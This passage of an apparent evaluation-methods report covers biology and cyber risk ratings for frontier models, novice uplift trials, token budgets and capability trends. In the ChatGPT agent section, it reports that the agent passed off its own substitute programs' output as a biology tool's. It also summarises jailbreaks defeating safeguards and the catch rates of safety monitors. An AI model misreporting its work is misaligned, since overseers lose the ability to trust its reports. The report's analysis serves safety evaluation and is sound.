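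The timing also depended on preparation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the safeguards in place before any model needed them, because it expected one soon would. Having them ready made it easier to act on uncertain evidence.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as high in biology, while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, but they were already close to the threshold. OpenAI argued that several small increases could together push a model over it. That is a sound reason not to compare each model only with the last one, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as high and not o3.

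The test results were mixed. On SecureBio's 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. It also partly succeeded at a simulated task of obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control, where it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In another test, it couldn't install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's. Seven experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, and thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement.

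OpenAI also quizzed contractors without a biology background, and the agent had no large effect on their scores. The contractors used a version with safeguards, however, so the result is weak evidence about the underlying model.

The high rating had consequences that medium had never had. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more, checked all traffic with two automated monitors and prepared to ban users who sought weapons information. On a set of difficult prompts from biologists, the agent's training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The first monitor caught 96% of biology-related content and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a hard test set. If these layers failed independently and the rates held for the same prompts, about 2% of unsafe answers to such prompts would get through:

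0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

Determined attackers look for methods that defeat several layers at once, so the real figure for them could be much higher. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked generally against early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven.

OpenAI's safeguards also covered experts creating or modifying known biological threats, which outside specialists had considered worrying. This scenario was close to the old definition of medium, a level OpenAI had removed three months earlier because it played no operational role.

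In August, OpenAI extended the precautionary high rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### When a developer can't rule out a risk

"We can't rule out that the model helps novices" is a much weaker claim than "the model helps novices". Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that one model meaningfully helps novices and a 10% chance that the next one does. If it raises safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 5%, the second model gets a higher rating, even though there is a 90% chance that it doesn't meaningfully help novices. A developer that waited until it was 90% sure that a model helped would leave both ratings unchanged.

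Adding safeguards can be right even when there is only a 10% chance that they are needed. If they cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth having when that chance is greater than C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost, that means any chance above 1%. This argument for precaution holds even if the model is probably not dangerous.

It also makes the ratings a poor measure of how fast capabilities grew. A rating based on failure to rule out a dangerous capability can rise because the model improved or because a test that used to provide reassurance no longer does. Both companies reported better performance, so the models had changed, but the move to high or ASL-3 doesn't show by how much.

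Anthropic's policy required it to act on its doubt, whereas OpenAI chose to, and its framework doesn't clearly require it to do the same next time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had suggested a remedy in April: adding a safety buffer to every test result to account for capabilities that better testing might reveal.

### The medium ratings in hindsight

The 2025 decisions can support o1-preview's medium rating, which meant that the model helped experts but did not enable novices. Ten months later, OpenAI had a clearly better model with web access and still lacked definitive evidence that it helped novices, so o1-preview had probably not crossed that threshold. OpenAI also described o3 as useful to experts, as it had described o1-preview.

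But the standard of proof had changed. In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview medium without results from novices, and Righetti argued at the time that OpenAI's tests could not rule out a high rating. The best later evidence for the medium rating was that o1-preview scored well below the median expert on the short-answer ProtocolQA questions. ChatGPT agent also scored below the median expert on those questions, but OpenAI treated it as high in July 2025, so by then a low score on that test was not enough to keep a model at medium.

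o1-preview's rating therefore holds up as an estimate of what the model could do, but OpenAI was too confident in excluding help for novices. GPT-4o's low rating looks shakier. That model had already matched experts with internet access, and OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, another chat model, medium six months later. Part of the apparent rise with o1-preview may come from having rated GPT-4o too low.

If OpenAI had given o1-preview a high rating as a precaution in September 2024, it might have had to delay the release or restrict access to the model. The protections for ChatGPT agent drew on more than a year of work, so many of them would probably not have been ready for o1-preview.

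## Trials of whether models help novices in biology

By mid-2025, models outscored specialists on many written biology tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models helped novices. The test scores didn't show whether novices would get more done with a model than without one. Two studies published in February 2026 measured this directly, using largely the same models. In one, novices with models were more than three times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without, but in the other, they were no more likely to finish a sequence of laboratory work.

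### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had questioned OpenAI's tests of o1-preview the year before.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers let 77 of them use models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

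The tasks used harmless materials to model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The available models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. None had safety classifiers switched on.

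The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the group with models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
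| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent tasks, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 10% of the time.

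People with models also got further in tasks they didn't finish. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. The result is consistent with a small benefit in getting started.

### Why the trial could have missed a moderate benefit

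Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real. Experts and forecasters they surveyed expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. The actual rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, which left very few successes to compare.

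Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the model group would have needed 13 successes for a statistically significant result. The researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 1,800 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on a 6.6% completion rate.

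The trial is still good evidence that eight weeks with a mid-2025 model doesn't usually enable a novice to complete this work. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true completion rate is unlikely to be above 13%. But the trial is poor evidence on whether models double a low success rate.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

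A 1.42-fold gain would raise a 10% success rate to about 14%. If a project required three independent tasks, a gain of that size on each would make the project nearly three times as likely to succeed (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The trial showed no sign of such compounding, as the estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Large gains on computer-based tasks

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, and answered questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using the internet with models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer coding or design task, either with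 models or without.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, p / (1 − p), where p is accuracy. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On its human pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, and scored lower on the fourth, molecular biology (25.3% against 32.5%). The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the tests.

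Models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. The models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with the novices' 42.2%. Many participants must have been able to get a correct answer from a model but submitted a different one. About half said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. Novices with models scored higher than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used only 18 questions and a few participants had found questions from the test online.

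On one long virology design task, people scored 53% with models and 58% without, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect left little for a model to add. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find information, but one task with about 15 participants can't establish that.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models had no evident difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure comes from participants' written comments, so it includes anyone who worked around a refusal without mentioning it.

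### Why the results differ

The difference between the studies is probably not due to chance, because the 3.5-fold gain on computer tasks is above 2.62-fold, the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task. It isn't due to the choice of models either, since participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The obvious explanation is that computer-based tasks leave out the physical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text.

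But manual skill can't be the whole explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on technique and on judging cells by eye, yet the evidence of a benefit was strongest there. Cloning, where models gave no visible benefit, involves a good deal of work on paper to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested their first materials sooner but got the correct ones at about the same rate as those without, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Outside scientists had seen a similar weakness in o1-preview, which made mistakes tracking positions in DNA sequences. Molecular biology was also the only subject in which novices with models did worse than the experts on the computer tasks.

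Novices also failed to get information that the models could have provided, perhaps because they had to frame the questions and judge the replies themselves. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used models more did not do clearly better at cell culture, which is evidence that heavier use would not have been enough, though those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

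Confident mistakes are probably also more serious in a laboratory than on a test, because they can ruin days of work rather than lose one mark. On the computer tasks, novices who used models and said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average.

These results do not show that the gap will last. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors with sequences. Their participants also could not study outside the sessions. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

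### What the trials show about reasoning models

Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning training, because both compared access to many models with access to none. In the laboratory trial, participants could choose among reasoning models such as o3 and chat models such as GPT-4.5, and no group had only chat models. Comparing participants by the model they preferred wouldn't solve this, because those who chose o3 may have differed in other ways from those who chose GPT-4.5.

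Older results suggest that chat models could already provide much of the benefit on written tasks. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, the midpoints of Righetti's estimates are 25% correct answers for novices with the internet alone and 60% for those with the model. The odds of a correct answer were therefore 4.5 times as high with the model, close to the 4.16 found with mostly newer models, though the questions were different and the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic's planning trial, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the chat model before it, supports the same conclusion.

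To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a trial would need a third group using a chat model of similar scale. If completion rates matched those in the laboratory trial, it would also need thousands of people, so computer-based tasks would be a more practical start.

In September 2024, OpenAI claimed that o1-preview did not enable novices to create a biological threat. The laboratory result makes that claim more plausible in hindsight, because Hong and colleagues tested considerably stronger models and about 95% of the people who had them still didn't complete the core sequence. OpenAI had no such evidence when it made the claim. The result doesn't contradict the precautionary ratings of 2025, which needed only a reasonable doubt about whether models gave meaningful help. The trial is still compatible with models doubling the success rate.

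### How much uplift is too much

Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help for a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for settling this before a trial begins and describes how Amazon applied them. The criteria cover who counts as a novice, which threats and attack stages the trial includes, and what comparison it uses. For biology, a participant needs at least one relevant college-level course but can't have finished a degree in the subject. Uplift counts as material if the improvement over public tools is statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful.

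Amazon's trial had three groups, and experts graded their written plans without knowing which group had produced them. One group planned with the internet alone, one planned with a model from the start, and one planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. But no group revised its plans without a model, so a second day of work might account for some of the improvement.

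The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In biology, good instructions again came without a confirmed benefit, and this time laboratory work could not explain the gap because the study involved none.

If a safety rule counts uplift only when it is statistically significant, a developer that recruits fewer people is more likely to pass, because a small trial has little power to detect uplift. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to fall below a stated limit, which would favor larger trials. The laboratory trial's interval for uplift on a typical task has an upper end of 2.62, so it would pass a threefold limit but fail a twofold one.

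Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, would base thresholds for misuse on the extra harm that a model is expected to cause. For each type of attack, they calculate harm with and without AI:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Uplift trials measure only how much models change the chance of success. Because researchers recruit the participants and assign the tasks, a trial can't show whether access to models would lead more people to try. If 100 people a year each made one attempt with a 1% chance of success, one success a year would be expected. A 1.42-fold uplift would raise that to about 1.4, or to about 2.8 if models also doubled the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues worked through illustrative figures for hacking, using estimates of cybercrime losses and results from cyber ranges, but judged the evidence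 in biology too limited to support a numerical threshold.

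## How reasoning effort and sampling change the result

Trials with people take months, so most published results still come from automated tests. Evaluators had few settings to choose when a chat model answered each question once. A reasoning model may use a few hundred tokens on a question or tens of thousands, and an agent may use tens of millions on one task. The score depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows.

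### What an evaluator has to set

| Setting | What it controls | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | How hard the model works, on a scale such as low to high | Higher effort helps with problems that take many steps and does little for recall |
| Thinking budget | The most tokens the model may use in its chain of thought | A tight budget cuts reasoning short |
| Output limit | The most tokens in one reply | A reply that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong |
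| Temperature | The randomness in choosing each token | Higher values make attempts more varied, which helps when one success is enough |
| Number of attempts | How often the model may try each task | Pass@k can only rise with k |
| Combining answers | Whether the score uses one answer, a vote or any success | Counting any success gives the highest score |
| Tool-call limit | How many commands or messages an agent may use | A low limit makes long tasks fail first |
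| Agent program | How the software runs commands and keeps track of earlier steps | A better program rescues runs that would have failed on small errors |

The software divides the model's score for each possible next token by a setting called temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so a token that is three times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes nine times as likely at 0.5. A lower temperature therefore makes attempts more alike, which leaves less to gain from repeating them.

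Majority voting favors a model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options, the majority of 11 independent answers is right about 75% of the time. If it has only a 40% chance, voting lowers its accuracy to about 25%.

Some settings limit the effect of others. A budget of 10 million tokens is of little use to an agent whose context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, holds only 200,000. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore replaced older steps with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

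### Why twelve attempts solved only 70%

With browsing, deep research solved 29.6% of OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag challenges in single attempts. If every challenge had that chance and the attempts were independent, the share solved at least once in twelve attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.296)¹² ≈ 0.985

OpenAI reported 70%. The calculation goes wrong because some challenges are much harder than others. If challenge i has its own chance of success pᵢ, the expected score is an average over all n challenges:

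pass@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose the model always solves 10% of the challenges, never solves 30%, and solves each of the other 60% on a third of its attempts. It would score 30% with one attempt and 69.5% with twelve, close to both of OpenAI's figures.

Other mixtures fit as well. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each of 55% of the challenges and a 60% chance of solving each of the rest, it would also score about 30% with one attempt and 70% with twelve. Distinguishing the two mixtures would take more than twelve attempts. With 100, the first would still give 70%, while the second would give more than 99%.

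The reported 70% may also be too high, because it includes runs that found published solutions and because OpenAI used the "best set" of 16 runs. The standard method averages over every possible choice of 12 runs, so a challenge solved in only one of the 16 would count as 0.75 of a point, but OpenAI may have given it full credit.

Smaller models are also much more likely to solve some challenges than others. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained for hacking solved 7.7% of one set of challenges with one attempt and 9.6% with two. If the model had been equally likely to solve every challenge, two attempts would have solved 14.8%.

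OpenAI's error margins for single attempts leave out this variation between challenges because the company resamples the attempts but keeps the set of challenges fixed. It warned that this can make the margins too narrow for small sets. The margins show how much a rerun on the same challenges might differ, which is less than the uncertainty about results on new challenges.

### How hacking scores grow with the budget

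Evaluators can also use more computation by letting a single attempt run longer. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests it ran alongside Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

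When the success rate grows logarithmically with the number of tokens, each equal gain requires multiplying the tokens by the same factor. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points for 25 times the tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens.

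*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same logarithmic pattern by modeling reasoning as a random search through a network of skills. The derivation makes the pattern easier to understand, but it is only modest evidence that the pattern will continue, because researchers already knew the pattern.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a large effect on time horizons, measured as the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. With the smaller budget, AISI had measured time horizons doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours long.

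Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 78 hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum grew with human working time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. AISI's simulated company attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

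METR's results therefore also depend on the token budgets it set. The 8 million tokens it allowed DeepSeek-R1 would have been a tight limit for AISI's longest tasks. But AISI cites METR's findings as a sign that steady gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software work.

Running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model needed more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. The model may have been stuck for most of each attempt. However, a single doubling is a weak test if performance grows logarithmically with the token budget.

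### Where the gains level off

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran six models on five tests outside security and reused AISI's data for two hacking tests. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the largest they tried. For tests with a range of usual budgets, the starting point is the top of the range.

| Test | Token budgets compared | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the limit |
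|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert mathematics | 1M and 10M | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5M | 11.9 | Some |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 7.3M and 10M | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16M and 30M | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 and 10M | 0.3 | None |
| AISI hacking challenges | Up to 50M | – | All ten |
| AISI simulated company attack | Up to 100M | – | Three of five |

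The gains can't be compared directly because the budgets rose by very different factors. The TerminalBench score rose only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by less than half a doubling, so the gain was about 2.8 points per doubling. The gain per doubling was 1.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath result is shaky because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about eight points.

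McFadyen and colleagues also set a low bar for "still improving". They applied the label to any curve that rose by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is nearly flat for practical purposes. They caution that a flat curve may be due to their agent program or grading, and doesn't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

More spending also doesn't help equally across security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and calculated what each would have achieved if it had stopped at a smaller budget. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but by very different amounts for different models. On a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using less money and fewer tokens than some of the other models.

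### Biology has little comparable evidence

None of these budget curves covers help with biological weapons. HealthBench comes closest, but advising patients is different from working out why an experiment failed. Its flat curve may also partly reflect the limits of the automatic grader.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested three models on troubleshooting, each with and without long reasoning.

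| Model | ProtocolQA, off and on | BioLP-bench, off and on | Cloning Scenarios, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0%, 73.2% | 28.0%, 30.3% | 39.4%, 45.5% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 46.3%, 63.0% | 15.4%, 18.9% | 21.2%, 24.2% |
| Qwen-3-8b | 29.6%, 52.8% | 9.1%, 12.2% | 24.2%, 21.2% |

Reasoning added 10 to 23 points on ProtocolQA but only two to four on BioLP-bench, although both test the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was multiple choice here, while BioLP-bench requires a written answer, so some of the larger gain may again have come from eliminating wrong options. The differences on Cloning Scenarios amount to one or two of its 33 questions. Two settings are too few to show where the gains level off, so it is unknown how much a far larger reasoning budget would add in biology.

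How an evaluator spends the budget may matter more here. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where longer attempts had added almost nothing, but by only three points on FrontierMath. The HealthBench gain would help only someone who could pick out the best answer.

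Feedback on each answer also raised scores. When the models could resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right. Hackers learn immediately whether an attempt worked, while in a laboratory this may take days and uses up materials.

### The cost of a run

With the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 on an average run and less than $60 on the most expensive. Irregular's runs cost under $1 for easy challenges and up to $20 for most harder ones, though a few cost nearly $100. Testing becomes expensive when runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

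Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, runs that stop at $2 succeed 2% of the time, those that stop at $10 succeed 20% of the time, and those that stop at $60 succeed 30% of the time, so the cost per success is $100, $50 and $200 respectively. Stopping at $10 and starting again would be cheapest, but an evaluator who did only that might miss tasks that no $10 run can solve. AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success followed this pattern on difficult challenges, falling at first and then rising.

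### Unequal limits for chat and reasoning models

In its biology tests, Shanghai AI Lab limited non-reasoning models to 4,096 output tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, and set no limit for reasoning models. This difference alone can make reasoning models score higher. Suppose a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model could each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but the limit cuts off 20% of the non-reasoning model's replies before they reach an answer. If those replies would have been right as often as the others, the non-reasoning model would score 48% and seem 12 percentage points worse.

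How much this distorted the results depends on how often replies hit the limit. On ProtocolQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and DeepSeek-V3 48.1%. The limit could explain the whole gap only if it cut off about 37% of V3's replies, which seems unlikely on multiple-choice questions. It could still account for a few points, and the laboratory could have removed the doubt by giving both models the same limit.

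Its hacking test set more equal limits for the models. Each had one run at each of Cybench's 40 challenges, with up to 30 messages and three submissions. R1 solved 25% and V3 10%, according to the results table, though the laboratory's written conclusions misstate both figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nine challenges with reasoning and eight without. The submission limit probably mattered little, because 83 of the 90 successes across all models came on the first submission. But the message limit didn't ensure equal computation, because a reasoning model can think for thousands of tokens within each message.

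These limits can also affect a risk rating. Shanghai AI Lab proposed an early warning when a model solves more than 40% of Cybench, and none of the models it tested came close. In the US institute's tests of late 2024, o1 solved 45% of the same 40 challenges with 100 messages and ten attempts. o4-mini, released four months after o1, solved 22.5% under the Shanghai rules. The agent programs also differed, but a percentage threshold means little unless it specifies how many messages and attempts the model is allowed.

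McFadyen and colleagues matched conditions more strictly, giving every model the same agent program, the same total budget for each test and up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They set effort to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, but nobody outside the companies can check whether these labels stand for similar amounts of work.

Models with the same token limit can still use different amounts of computation. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that the main part of the computation for each token is about two operations per parameter the model uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an open model with 501.3 billion parameters that uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 47 billion operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations, over four times as many.

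How evaluators should compare a chat model with a reasoning model depends on what they want to learn. To test whether reasoning training makes better use of computation, they can give both models the same total amount and let the chat model use it for extra attempts or revisions. OpenAI did something like this when it let GPT-4o vote over 64 answers to each mathematics problem, which raised its score by only four points. To find out which model is more dangerous, evaluators should run each at its own best setting, even if one uses far more tokens. The second comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the gap between the models.

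### Choosing a budget for a risk test

A developer that wants to claim a model can't do something should test it at maximum effort, because a model that fails at low effort might succeed if given longer. Testing at the effort ordinary users get is better for estimating everyday misuse, which depends on what is cheap and easy to access. But results at that setting can look reassuring simply because the product's default effort is low.

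An attacker may be able to afford more attempts than an evaluator makes. Suppose each run costs $10 and has a 0.5% chance of finding a usable exploit. If runs are independent, an attacker who spends $10,000 on 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of at least one success, while an evaluator who makes twelve attempts has a 94% chance of seeing none. This difference matters most when attackers can work on their own copy of the software. In biology, an attacker would need time and materials to check each answer, so the price of tokens is a poor guide to how many attempts they could make.

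The amount of computation an attacker can afford also grows after a model's release. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of model use fell by 90% over 18 months. If that continued, an attack that needed $10,000 of computation at release would cost $1,000 a year and a half later.

This is one reason to treat a score at release as a lower bound. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompts, further training, longer runs or new agent programs may also raise the score later. METR's adapted agent raised o1-preview's score in this way.

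However, a score is a lower bound on the model's real ability only if the successes are genuine. Published solutions can inflate the score, and so can a scoring rule that picks out the right answer for the user.

A test with a token limit can miss more of the capability of one version of a model than of another. AISI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's cyber ranges at 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues used a later version, which completed most of the steps in the simulated company attack but levelled off before 100 million tokens.

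## Whether the capability trend broke in 2024

Distinguishing a one-off jump from a faster trend requires several years of results. Such records exist for general ability, mathematics and software, and there are a few for hacking.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The strongest case for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which tracks four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale.
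- METR's 50% time horizon enters as a logarithm, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- A mathematics index combines several sets of competition and research problems.
- WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools.

To put models that took different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI assumed that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

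P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right 50% of the time, and a model one unit better is right 73%. Epoch AI then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time.

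| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line, y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace changed once, on a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented, y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic, y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
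| Exponential, y = a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic, y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score goes to infinity on a particular date |

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, even if the extra parameters only fit noise. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the earlier models and measured its error in predicting the later ones. It then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

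Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall across the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The conclusions held when Epoch AI changed which releases it counted. On any single measure, though, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a constant pace than for a separate trend among reasoning models.

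To predict a later model's score, the two-line curve also needs information that a real forecaster would have lacked, namely whether that model will be a reasoning model. In early 2024, the public had no reason to expect such a category.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working with few attempts and no tools, as WeirdML requires. But the series includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a break could easily be missed.

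### A break before o1-preview

Epoch AI estimated the date of the break in ECI from the data and found that the pace of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In METR's series, the break came in October 2024 and the pace rose by only 40%, much less than the two- to threefold difference between the separate trend lines.

Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models show why the earlier date is awkward for an explanation based on reasoning training.

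| Model | Type | Released | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chat | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | April 2025 | 137.4 | 131.6–139.2 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7–139.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |

OpenAI's chat models gained less than two points in the 13 months before April 2024 and about ten in the year after. Progress in chat models had therefore sped up too, possibly because of better data or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before models reasoned at length. Later chat models may also have learned from the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek-V3 did, but that can't explain a change in April 2024.

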